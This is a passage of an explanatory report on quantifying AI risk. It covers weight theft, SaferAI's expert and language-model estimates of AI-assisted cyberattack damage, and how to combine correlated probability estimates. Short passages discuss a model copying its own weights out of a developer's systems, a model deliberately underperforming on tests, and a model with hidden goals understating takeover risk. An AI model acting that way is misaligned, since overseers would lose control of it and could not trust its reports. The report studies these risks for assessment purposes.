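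A security level isn't a probability of theft. To get one, the analyst must estimate how often each kind of attacker would try and how often an attempt would succeed. Suppose that a developer faces 20 attempts a year by criminals, each with a 0.2% chance of success, and one by an intelligence agency with a 20% chance. If the attempts are independent, the yearly risk of theft is

1 − 0.998^20 × 0.8 = 0.23, or 23%.

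Without the intelligence agency, the risk would be 3.9%. Most of the risk comes from a single attempt that the developer may never detect, while the attempts its staff regularly see contribute little. A good record of stopping criminals is therefore weak evidence that the weights are safe.

Security levels can also become outdated because they rate defences against particular kinds of attacker. If AI lets a criminal group work as well as an intelligence agency, unchanged defences that used to stop such groups may no longer do so. OpenAI says it strengthened its security controls after early tests could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" cyber threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. A stronger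 model is also more attractive to steal, so attempts may become more frequent as well as more likely to succeed.

### Copying by the model itself

To copy itself, a model must attempt to do so, obtain its weights, move them out unnoticed, and find computers to run on. Tests usually cover only one or two of these steps.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks how well models do on simplified versions of tasks an AI system would have to complete to spread to other computers by itself. These tests measure part of the last condition. Because the tasks are simplified, success doesn't show that a model could do the same while a developer or cloud company was trying to stop it. Failure is somewhat more informative, as long as the testers gave the model good tools and enough time.

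Jones and colleagues studied the first condition by asking a model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to copy its weights or other important information elsewhere. They varied the instructions that assign the model a role, such as medical assistant, and forecast the probability that it would choose that option under the worst of up to 90,000 such instructions. For this and two similar kinds of behaviour, their forecasts differed from the true probability by five percentage points on average. They note, however, that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work. A model may also answer differently if it suspects a test.

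Zero Energy is relevant to the middle conditions, though no range reproduces a developer's own network. The extra access that the models got by mistake is a less serious flaw here than in a test of outside attackers. A model that writes code inside a developer's systems already has some access, so the mistake may have made the test more realistic for this case. The absence of defenders is a more serious flaw here, because a developer can watch its own models much more closely than a typical company watches its network.

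### What security engineers can judge

Security engineers have good evidence for some parts of exfiltration. They can count who has access to the weights, check how quickly staff respond to a practice intrusion, and measure how much data can leave the network. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, copying them out at ten megabytes a second takes about 28 hours. At a hundredth of that speed it takes 116 days, which gives staff far more time to notice. An engineer can test whether a limit on transfer speed works without knowing who the attacker is.

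Engineers who detect many attacks by criminals can also judge those attacks fairly well. Their experience is a much weaker guide to a top-priority operation by an intelligence agency, which is designed to leave no trace and may happen once or never in an engineer's career. It is no guide to whether a future model would try to copy itself. An analyst should therefore describe the attacker's skill and access to engineers, ask them how likely an attempt is to succeed, and get the probability of an attempt from other sources.

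## Asking experts for the numbers: nine models of AI-assisted cyber attack

Tests can show how often an AI model takes over a practice network, but not how many criminal groups would use it or how much their victims would lose, so an analyst has to ask people for those numbers. SaferAI did this for cyberattacks, using the six-stage method described at the start. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of the yearly damage from attacks with and without AI. Human experts estimated the uplift from AI in only one of the nine, and a language model estimated it in the rest.

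### Choosing the scenarios

SaferAI defined each scenario by its attacker, target and method. It took the types of attacker from a RAND scale of operational capacity (OC), which runs from amateurs at OC1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at OC5. Its initial categories allowed 560 combinations, according to the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues. The team favoured attacks that have been common. It dropped unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and attacks in which AI would make little difference, and refined the list with four cybersecurity experts.

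| Attackers | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| OC1: individual amateurs | Invoice fraud against smaller companies |
| OC2: one to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft for extortion; theft and sale of login details |
| OC3: about ten professionals with up to $1 million | Disruption of online services; ransomware against a smaller company; ransomware against a large company |
| OC4: leading state hacking organisations | Sabotage of a regional power company; sabotage of a major power company |
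| OC5: a leading state's top-priority unit | Theft of secrets from a defence company |

The two ransomware scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, and so do the two sabotage scenarios. SaferAI paired them to see whether AI would let attackers move on to bigger and better-defended victims.

### One complete model

SaferAI published one model in full. It covers ransomware attacks by OC3 groups on companies with 75–250 employees and yearly revenue of $10–50 million. The attackers both steal and encrypt the company's data, then demand a ransom. As in the other eight models,

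yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The formula resembles FAIR, a framework that Jackson and colleagues call the most mature earlier attempt to quantify cyber risk. FAIR also combines the frequency of attacks, the target's vulnerability and the size of the loss, but it has no way to trace how a particular AI ability would help an attacker.

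SaferAI estimated the number of attackers by starting with a rough figure of 700 "affiliates", who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by a larger criminal organisation. It assumed that 200 of these were ten-person groups, that 40% of the groups attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in by the method in the scenario. This leaves about nine groups, which SaferAI rounded to ten.

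The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 objectives. SaferAI kept only those that were necessary and didn't overlap with another step. It left out evading the company's defences, for instance, because the estimates for the other steps already allow for that. Eleven objectives remained. SaferAI treated the two preparatory ones as certain to succeed and multiplied the other nine:

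0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.064, or 6.4%.

A successful attack costs the victim $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. With 200 attempts per group, the yearly damage without AI is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $815,000 = $104 million.

SaferAI reports $102 million because it rounds the damage per attack to $0.8 million.

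The number of attempts is the weakest figure, because criminals don't publish their failures. SaferAI calculated it in three ways, getting 150 from the working time of ten people, 350 from records of past successes, and 400 from the number of ransoms a group might need to stay motivated, and then settled on 200. The second and third calculations assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, although the model's steps give 6.4%.

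The records of past successes are also ambiguous. They suggest roughly three or four a year per affiliate, but an affiliate can be one person or a whole group. SaferAI read this as three or four per person, which gives about 35 a year for a ten-person group. If an affiliate is a whole group, the figure is three or four for all ten people. The model implies 200 × 0.064, or about 13, which is between the two.

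A rough check by SaferAI supports the middle value. If all of the roughly 3,000 people who carry out such attacks earned as much as those in the model, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. The research company Chainalysis put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The same calculation would give about $1.7 billion with 35 successes per group and about $170 million with 3.5. But the check depends on the guess of 3,000 people, and it covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the damage.

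A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, SaferAI secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but only one reviewer was tested, and noticing a planted error is easier than knowing the right value. Murray and colleagues also worry that reviewers who see a finished model will stay close to its numbers.

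### From test scores to attack steps

To estimate uplift, SaferAI needed risk indicators that would show how capable an AI model is. It considered 24 sets of cybersecurity tests, looking for realistic tasks that it could rank by difficulty and for tests on which the best models still scored well below the maximum. It chose Cybench, which consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which consists of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

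In a typical question, the expert supposes that a certain task is the hardest one an AI model can solve, then estimates how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to succeed at a given step. "Can solve" means that the model succeeds more than nine times out of ten on that task and on every easier one. The expert also assumes that the model's safeguards don't hinder the group.

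Real AI models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so SaferAI had to convert their results into a cutoff in its ranking of tasks from easiest to hardest. The best BountyBench result it knew of came from OpenAI's o3, which had found five of the flaws within three tries each. These ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, plus three much harder ones. Experts who answer the question are therefore judging a hypothetical model whose abilities may differ a lot from o3's.

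Experts also objected that some benchmark tasks had little to do with the step they were judging. The clearest case was the chance that a victim pays a ransom. SaferAI linked this step to Cybench because some of the puzzles involve encryption, but many experts found it hard to infer from a model's puzzle-solving how well it would negotiate a ransom. They noted that AI companies now train models heavily on technical problems, so a model can become much better at programming without becoming more persuasive. Murray and colleagues accept that neither benchmark suits this step, and add that the size of the ransom may not depend on AI at all.

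The benchmarks are also becoming outdated. The best Cybench score SaferAI used in its study was 55%, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the end of 2025, the top score had reached 82%, according to the Epoch AI figures given earlier, and models have since taken over a far harder simulated network. Cybench therefore probably no longer separates the best models, and by SaferAI's own criteria it would be a poor choice today. BountyBench left more room for improvement, since o3 scored only 12.5%. But o3 dates from early 2025, and Murray and colleagues note that the public ranking was already missing newer models when they used it. An analyst would have to run BountyBench on current models before relying on it, and add harder tests such as cyber ranges.

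### How the experts answered

SaferAI used the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first answers alone and writes down their reasons. The group then discusses the answers, everyone answers again in private, and the organisers combine the second set. The private first round keeps confident speakers from setting the numbers for everyone, while the discussion brings out misunderstandings and facts that only one person knew.

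For each question, the experts gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce the overconfidence people show when asked for a range at a fixed level, such as 90%.

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert judged ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, giving four numbers per question in each of two rounds. That came to 400 numbers per expert, along with the reasons for them. To save effort, SaferAI didn't ask about steps that already had a success rate of at least 85%, since AI could hardly raise that rate. The study still took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, which is why SaferAI did it for only one scenario.

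Superforecasters led the discussion, which raised considerations that no benchmark measures. Some experts argued that the main barriers to new ransomware groups aren't technical, because suppliers have demanded deposits from affiliates and victims may not take an unknown group's threats seriously. Others replied that newcomers could manage without a supplier, or that existing groups could switch to this kind of attack.

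Not all of the answers were careful. One expert's estimate for the AI-assisted case was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average, as they should if they think the others are equally well informed. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. An expert with a low correlation wasn't necessarily wrong, because the whole group could be mistaken.

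Experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. A step that already succeeds 80% of the time can become at most 1.25 times as likely to succeed, whereas the number of attackers could grow tenfold. The quantities therefore deserve a larger share of the experts' time than their small share of the questions.

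### Whose numbers count most

SaferAI gave its experts equal weight. Its Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random, draws every value from that expert's ranges, calculates the damage and repeats. Keeping each expert's answers together affects the result. Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a 90% chance of success and another gives each 10%. Their chances of both steps succeeding are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging each step first would give 50% × 50%, or 25%.

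When experts' answers are weighted equally, one extreme answer can dominate the average. If eight experts each expect $100 million of damage and the ninth expects $5 billion, the average is $644 million, and most of that comes from the ninth expert. Something similar happened in SaferAI's study, where the average of the human experts' results was above the middle half of the distribution. It therefore matters a lot whether the expert with the extreme view has a good record.

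The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for testing how well calibrated experts are. Along with the real questions, experts answer test questions whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a low value that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value.

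The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. With 20 test questions, an expert for whom 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers fall in the four intervals matches the ideal and scores 1. An expert with 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.6. One with 5, 5, 5 and 5, whose 90% ranges missed half of the answers, scores about 0.0001. The analyst weights each expert by this score multiplied by a second score, which rewards narrow ranges so that experts don't gain weight by giving uselessly wide ones. Experts below a minimum calibration score get no weight. If the three experts in the example gave equally narrow ranges, the first would get about 62% of the weight, the second 38% and the third almost none.

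The evidence broadly favours the method. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke analysed 33 studies, using most of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the combined forecasts. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration with the narrowness of the ranges. The gain came from narrower ranges. Calibration on the held-back questions was somewhat worse than with equal weights, which is a drawback for someone who mainly wants to avoid missing a large risk. Another caveat is that Cooke invented the method he was helping to test.

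SaferAI gave its experts calibration exercises for practice but didn't use the results to weight their estimates. Calibration questions about cybersecurity could draw on figures like those behind the ransomware baseline, such as the share of victims who paid in the latest quarter, as long as the experts hadn't seen them. Good answers would show that an expert knows ransomware and gives honest ranges. They would be weaker evidence that the expert can estimate how much AI will change those figures, so at least some questions should ask about unpublished results of AI trials.

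### A language model in place of the experts

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts, including a network defender, a malware analyst and an intelligence analyst. The averages included no human answers, though one human expert checked the results for implausible values. SaferAI's instructions gave each imaginary expert a background and a bias. The defender, for example, was told to be conservative about what attackers can do. Some of the variety in the answers therefore comes from these instructions, and the five still disagreed less than the nine humans did.

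SaferAI compared the language model's estimates with the human experts' on the ransomware scenario. For probabilities, the model's estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, they were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's. The model also sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI, which makes no sense when the more capable AI can do everything the other can.

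The methodology paper describes earlier tests by SaferAI in which the estimates were consistent in other ways. They changed in the right direction when the attacker or the defences became stronger, and using one benchmark instead of the other moved them by less than four percentage points. Consistency is necessary but doesn't guarantee accuracy. Comparing the estimates with the humans' numbers doesn't show whose are right either, because nobody knows the true values.

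The language model's most likely values for the ransomware scenario show how small changes add up.

| Quantity | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves every task in both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running their software | 50% | 61% | 60% |
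| Gaining higher access rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Reaching other computers | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
| Victims who pay | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |

With the four remaining steps unchanged, the chance of success rises from 6.4% without AI to about 10% with late-2025 AI and 13% with the stronger AI. Multiplying everything gives yearly damage of $104 million without AI, roughly $245 million with late-2025 AI and $560 million with the stronger AI. The total grows more than fivefold even though no single row more than doubles.

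As with Righetti's model, multiplying the central values only approximates the full simulation's result. SaferAI's simulation gives a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion for late-2025 AI, and $30 million to $2.9 billion for the stronger AI. The uncertainty within each case is far larger than the difference between the two cases.

### Results across the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, late-2025 AI increased the expected damage. The increase was largest for invoice fraud. The language model's explanation was that AI already helps criminals research people and write convincing personal emails. AI able to solve every benchmark task raised the risk further.

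The estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The language model reasoned that present AI tools can mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. That may be true of some tools, but part of the fall comes from the way the language model stated its uncertainty. It often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. SaferAI calculates the average of a quantity as

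(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If a baseline has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40, its average is 13.5. If the estimate with AI has the same most likely value but a range of 5 to 15, its average is 10. The expected damage then drops by about a quarter, although the best guess hasn't changed. An analyst can prevent this by asking for the ratio between the values with and without AI, instead of for each value separately.

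To find what drove the changes, SaferAI compared the logarithms of the factors' increases, because logarithms add up when the factors multiply. In the ransomware table, late-2025 AI multiplies the chance of success by about 1.6 and the total by about 2.4, so the chance of success accounts for ln 1.6 / ln 2.4, or a little over half, of the increase.

None of the four factors was the main driver in all nine models. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main driver, because the language model predicted that more attacks would bring a greater risk of arrest. Among the steps, AI helped most with getting into the network, running the attackers' software and causing the final damage. In the two paired comparisons, SaferAI found no clear sign that AI would lead ransomware groups to move on to large companies, but it did find a bigger increase in the number of attackers for major power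 companies than for regional ones.

These results depend on the estimates of quantities, which are the most doubtful. In the one scenario where SaferAI could compare them, the language model's estimates were much lower than the human experts'. If the humans were right, and the same holds in other scenarios, the risk models understate how much of the added risk comes from more attackers and greater damage, and overstate how much comes from attacks succeeding more often. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and consider the results more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. But better estimates of the quantities could change even the ranking of the four factors.

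### Asking AI about the risks of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has gone further and automated forecasts of the final outcome. In September 2026, it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which regularly collects direct estimates of the probability of various disasters from four leading AI models and reports the median.

| AI-caused catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | Four AI models, September 2026 | Human experts, May–June 2026 |
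|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Here the AI models gave higher figures than the humans, whereas SaferAI's language model gave lower ones, so an analyst can't correct for the difference with a fixed adjustment. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). When the institute asked each model to assume faster AI progress over the next six months than it otherwise would, the estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

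The institute justifies these forecasts by citing AI systems' record on its test questions. As with human forecasters, that record is limited evidence of how well they can forecast catastrophes decades away. Using AI systems also introduces a circularity that human forecasters don't have.

SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score to help define what current AI could do, then had the same model estimate how much AI with that score would help criminals. If the model misjudged the abilities of systems like itself, nothing else in the calculation would correct the mistake. SaferAI also used AI to rank the BountyBench tasks, although a human expert checked part of that ranking.

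Another problem is that AI models learn from what people have written, including published forecasts of AI risk. If their estimates are close to those of human experts, they may just be repeating those forecasts. Training also affects how a model talks about the dangers of AI, and the companies that train models have a commercial interest in the subject. In the worst case, a model with hidden goals would have a reason to give a low probability of AI takeover. That possibility hardly matters for estimating what it costs a company to recover from ransomware, but it matters a great deal for judging whether AI systems can be trusted.

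An analyst can reduce these problems without giving up the speed of AI forecasters. Cooke's test questions suit them well because a language model can answer hundreds at little cost, but the questions must be ones whose answers became known only after the model was trained. Using models from several developers makes it less likely that one company's training choices determine the result. The analyst should also pay human experts to answer independently for a sample of the steps, especially the quantities, before they see the model's answers.

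## Multiplying the steps: dependence and compounded error

After experts estimate the probability of each step, the analyst has to combine the estimates, and this can go wrong in two ways that people often confuse. First, success at one step may make success at the next more likely, which can make the total wrong even if every expert knows exactly how often their own step succeeds. Second, the estimates may err together because they come from the same people, tests or data, and stating every condition correctly doesn't prevent this.

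### When success at one step raises the chance of the next

If five steps each have a 30% chance and are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Now imagine that half of all possible worlds are easy for the attacker, with a 50% chance at each step, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Each step still succeeds 30% of the time on average, but the chance of all five succeeding is

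0.5 × 0.5⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 0.0156, or 1.6%,

which is more than six times as high. Almost all of it comes from the easy worlds.

The chain rule gives the same answer if the experts judge each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded. The first step has a 30% chance. An attacker who has succeeded once is in an easy world five times out of six, so the second step has a 43% chance. The third has a 48% chance, and the last two have almost 50% each. The product is 1.6%. An expert who answers 30% for every step makes the mistake Mueller made with the 20 equal barriers to nuclear terrorism.

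Even a weak correlation between pairs of steps can have a large effect on a long chain. In this example, the correlation between any two steps is only 0.19, on a scale where 0 means the steps are unrelated and 1 means they always succeed or fail together.

A common cause is a factor that makes several steps succeed or fail together. For AI threat models, the most important one is probably general AI ability. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. An attacker's skill and the quality of a country's defences can also affect many steps.

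Common causes can also link the chance of success to the number of attempts, a link that Murray and colleagues leave out of their cyber models. In an invented example, five groups make one attempt each in a year when 2% of attacks succeed, and 15 do so in a year when 10% succeed. If both kinds of year are equally likely, the averages are ten attempts and a 6% success rate, which multiply to 0.6 successes a year. The true average is

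(5 × 0.02 + 15 × 0.10) / 2 = 0.8.

Dependence can also lower the overall probability. An intruder who succeeds at an early step may set off an alarm, which makes the later steps harder. The analyst therefore can't correct for dependence by always raising the estimate.

### Common causes in nuclear power plants

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, because nuclear plants rely on backup equipment. A spare pump is of little use if whatever stops the first also stops the second. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, gives floods and earthquakes as examples of events that hit every part of a system at once. Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues (2017) developed a method for analysing which equipment would fail together in an earthquake.

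For more ordinary causes, such as poor maintenance or a design mistake, engineers count past failures. For a group of two pumps, they calculate the share of failure events in which both failed for the same reason. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this share as 1.07% for motor-driven pumps that fail to start.

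Even this small percentage makes a double failure roughly 20 times as likely if each pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. Two independent pumps would both fail about once in a million attempts. But at least one pump would fail in almost 2,000 of those attempts, and the common cause would make both fail in 1.07% of these, or about 21.

The same reasoning applies to an AI developer's safeguards. If three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests independently, one harmful request in 1,000 gets past all three. If all three rely on the same underlying model and miss the same requests, one in ten gets through.

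AI analysts can borrow the engineers' reasoning more easily than their numbers. Ma and colleagues found that, for the same pumps, double failures made up 1.5% of failures due to design, 1.9% of those due to human error and 3.5% of those due to environmental causes. The share also differs greatly between types of equipment. Even nuclear plants are producing little new data. They recorded 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. AI risk analysts have no comparable database of attacks that shows which steps succeeded together.

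### When the estimates are wrong together

Even if two pumps are physically independent, engineers may estimate their failure rate from the same records. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is 1%, and squaring it gives a one in 10,000 chance that both pumps fail. But the correct figure is the average of the two squares,

(0.001² + 0.019²) / 2 = 0.00018,

or 1.8 in 10,000. If the engineers have underestimated one pump's failure rate, they have underestimated the other's too. Nuclear engineers call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. Guidance on it appears in EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), from a research institute for the electricity industry.

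AI threat models have many sources of shared error. One expert may overestimate AI at every step, or the analyst may use the same benchmark for every step. Murray and colleagues are especially concerned that testers may fail to reveal everything a model can do, or that the model may deliberately do badly on tests. Either would make the estimated risk too low in every scenario, and they expect the probability of this to matter more than any other number in the calculation.

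We can calculate how much shared errors matter by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Suppose six small probabilities are each known within a factor of 2, meaning that the true value has a 90% chance of lying between half and double the best guess. If the errors are lognormal, the logarithm of each probability is normally distributed, with a 90% chance of lying within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The standard deviation of each logarithm, s, is therefore ln 2 / 1.645, or about 0.42.

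The logarithm of the product is the sum of the six logarithms. If every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ, the variance of the sum is

6s² + 30ρs² = s²(6 + 30ρ).

The first term comes from the six separate errors, and the second comes from the 15 pairs of steps, each counted twice. The square root is the standard deviation of the total, so the total is known within a factor of 2^√(6 + 30ρ).

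| Correlation between errors | Total known within a factor of | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 13 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 64 | 24 |

Independent errors partly cancel out because some estimates are too high and others too low. But if six steps are all off by a factor of 2 in the same direction, their product is off by a factor of 64. A Monte Carlo simulation that draws each step separately therefore gives a range that is far too narrow if the steps share their errors.

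SaferAI's simulation avoids part of this problem by keeping each expert's answers together, but it doesn't link the errors within one expert's answers. If an expert's best guesses are all too low for the same reason, the simulation treats those errors as unrelated.

The formula works only for small probabilities. Doubling an 80% chance would give an impossible 160%. Six steps at 80% multiply to 26%, so the true total can be at most 3.8 times that, whatever the correlation. For steps this likely, the analyst needs a distribution that stays between 0 and 1, such as the beta distributions SaferAI uses.

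### Why the mean can be far above the median

The last column of the table matters to anyone who multiplies best guesses. If each of the six best guesses is 10%, their product is one in a million. When the best guesses are medians and the errors are lognormal, this product is the median of the total. The mean is higher because the total can be far above the median but can't fall below zero. It equals the median multiplied by e^(variance/2). This gives a mean of 1.7 in a million if the errors are independent, 6.5 in a million if their correlation is 0.5, and 24 in a million if they are perfectly correlated.

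As in Righetti's bioterrorism model, the mean gives the overall chance of the event, so it is the right figure for a decision, but it is also the harder one to estimate. When the six errors move together, half of the mean comes from the most extreme 0.6% of cases, and an expert's 90% range gives very little information about those. In these cases, each step is at least 2.9 times as likely as the best guess. A step with a best guess above about 34% can't be 2.9 times as likely, because its probability would exceed 100%, so the factor of 24 is too high for such steps.

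Murray and colleagues also warn that their method probably underestimates risks with very long tails, and they recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately. An analyst should report both the mean and the median, and say how much of the mean comes from the extreme cases.

The analyst must also avoid correcting for the same uncertainty twice. In the first example in this section, uncertainty about whether the world is easy or hard can be treated as either dependence between events or shared error. An expert who raises the later steps to nearly 50% because the earlier ones succeeded has already allowed for this uncertainty. Multiplying that expert's answers gives the correct mean, and a further correction for correlation would make it too high. The range around the mean must still reflect the shared errors.

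### Ways to allow for dependence, and their costs

The simplest remedy is to ask better conditional questions. The analyst can ask, "Of the attackers who get through the first four steps, how many get through the fifth?" instead of asking how likely the fifth step is. Asking what those attackers and their AI systems are probably like also helps. This adds few questions but demands a lot of imagination from experts, who may adjust too little for a condition or read too much into it. Respondents may have read too much into one when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about a virology test.

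Another option is to make the common cause explicit by having experts estimate how likely the easy and hard worlds are, then judge each step in both. For five steps, that takes 11 answers instead of five, or 17 if there are three kinds of world. The analyst can also see which answers most affect the total. In the example, raising the chance per step in the easy world from 50% to 60% increases the total from 1.6% to 3.9%, while doubling the chance in the hard world makes almost no difference. The method only works if the analyst defines "easy" and "hard" precisely, for example by the length of tasks that AI can complete, and it removes only the dependence that this factor causes.

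A Bayesian network can include several common causes. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a simple example about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. AGI has a 30% chance of being feasible by some date, and there is a 60% chance of a strong incentive to build it. If it is feasible, the chance that someone builds it is 90% with the incentive and 5% without. The overall chance is therefore

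0.3 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.168, or 17%.

The post notes that the incentive may also affect whether anyone deploys the AGI. Suppose the chance of deployment is 90% with the incentive and 20% without it, which averages 62%. Multiplying 16.8% by 62% gives 10.4%, but following the incentive through both steps gives 14.7%. A single chain can also give 14.7% if an expert who knows that someone has built AGI infers that the incentive was almost certainly there and puts deployment at 88%. The post therefore goes too far in arguing that multiplying a single chain implicitly assumes one cause for each effect. With the network, though, experts don't have to infer in their heads whether the incentive was there.

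Larger networks soon take a lot of work to build. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends them for deciding when a risk has become too high, but notes that this would require many variables. It leaves open whether one large network or several smaller ones would work better.

Copulas are useful when an analyst expects numbers to move together but can't say exactly why. A copula is a function that describes how quantities vary together, separately from the range of each one. In a simulation, the computer draws a linked set of percentiles, such as the 90th for one step and the 85th for another, then looks up the value at that percentile in each step's own range. This makes high values tend to occur together without changing the experts' ranges. Touzet and colleagues consider copulas flexible but mathematically advanced, and warn that it can be hard to choose the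 right one.

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) applies copulas to processes with several stages, and allows that AI may change the correlations. It also uses Markov chains, in which the probabilities at each stage depend on how the previous stage ended. These can represent an AI system that makes minor failures rarer but creates a small new chance of a catastrophic one. An analyst would need data or expert judgment for every such change.

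### Whether a poor estimate of correlation is better than none

The number of possible correlations grows much faster than the number of steps. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters have 10 possible correlations and ten parameters have 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that analysts rarely justify this assumption. But they also warn that modelling the dependence can introduce new parameters that are too uncertain for the modelling to be worthwhile.

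Estimating 45 correlations one by one would probably be a mistake, partly because the answers might contradict each other. If the errors at steps A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do those at B and C, then those at A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. An expert who judges each pair separately could easily say 0.3.

Correlations between pairs of steps also don't determine the probability that the whole chain succeeds. In the example of easy and hard worlds, each step had a 30% chance, any two steps had a correlation of 0.19, and the whole chain succeeded 1.6% of the time. Now suppose that every step is certain to succeed in 7.5% of worlds, and that each has an independent 24% chance in the rest. The averages and correlations are the same, but all five steps succeed 7.6% of the time, almost five times as often. Even an analyst who knew all ten correlations exactly would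 need to know how the common cause works to tell which probability was right.

This doesn't justify leaving dependence out, which amounts to guessing that every correlation is zero. Zero is a poor guess for errors about AI ability, since an analyst who underestimates AI at one step has probably underestimated it at others. If the true correlation in the six-step example is 0.5, the correct factor is 24. Guessing 0.25 gives 13, which is too low but much closer than the 5.5 from assuming independence.

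A bad guess at the correlation can also be further from the truth than assuming independence. If the true correlation is 0.1, a guess of 0.5 gives a factor of 24 when the right answer is 8. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has warned that uncertain modelling of common causes can overstate the risk enough to affect decisions. For example, Ma and colleagues describe a concern that engineers overestimate joint failures when they apply rates from equipment within one reactor unit to equipment in different units, where the links are probably weaker. An AI analyst could make the same mistake by measuring how strongly abilities are correlated in one company's models and applying the result to every model.

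The best compromise is to model the one or two most important common causes and test a few values for the remaining correlation. NRC guidance similarly requires a nuclear risk model to be detailed enough to represent the major dependencies, but not every detail. If a developer would add a safeguard whether the correlation was 0, 0.5 or 1, a more precise estimate is unnecessary. If the decision depends on the correlation, the analyst should say so and look for better evidence about the common cause.

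### When the steps don't quite join

Multiplication also assumes that each step starts exactly where the previous one ended. Vague wording can break this link even when the list of steps is complete. Suppose one expert gives a 60% chance that criminals will "get into the network", and counts control of a single employee's computer. The next expert gives a 70% chance that criminals who are "in the network" can shut the company down, but imagines that they already control its main servers. The product is 42%. If only 40% of intruders get from one computer to the main servers, the true figure is

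0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168, or 17%.

Both experts may be right about the situations they imagined, but the calculation leaves out what happens between those situations. If the definitions overlap instead, the calculation counts the shared part twice, and the final estimate is too low.

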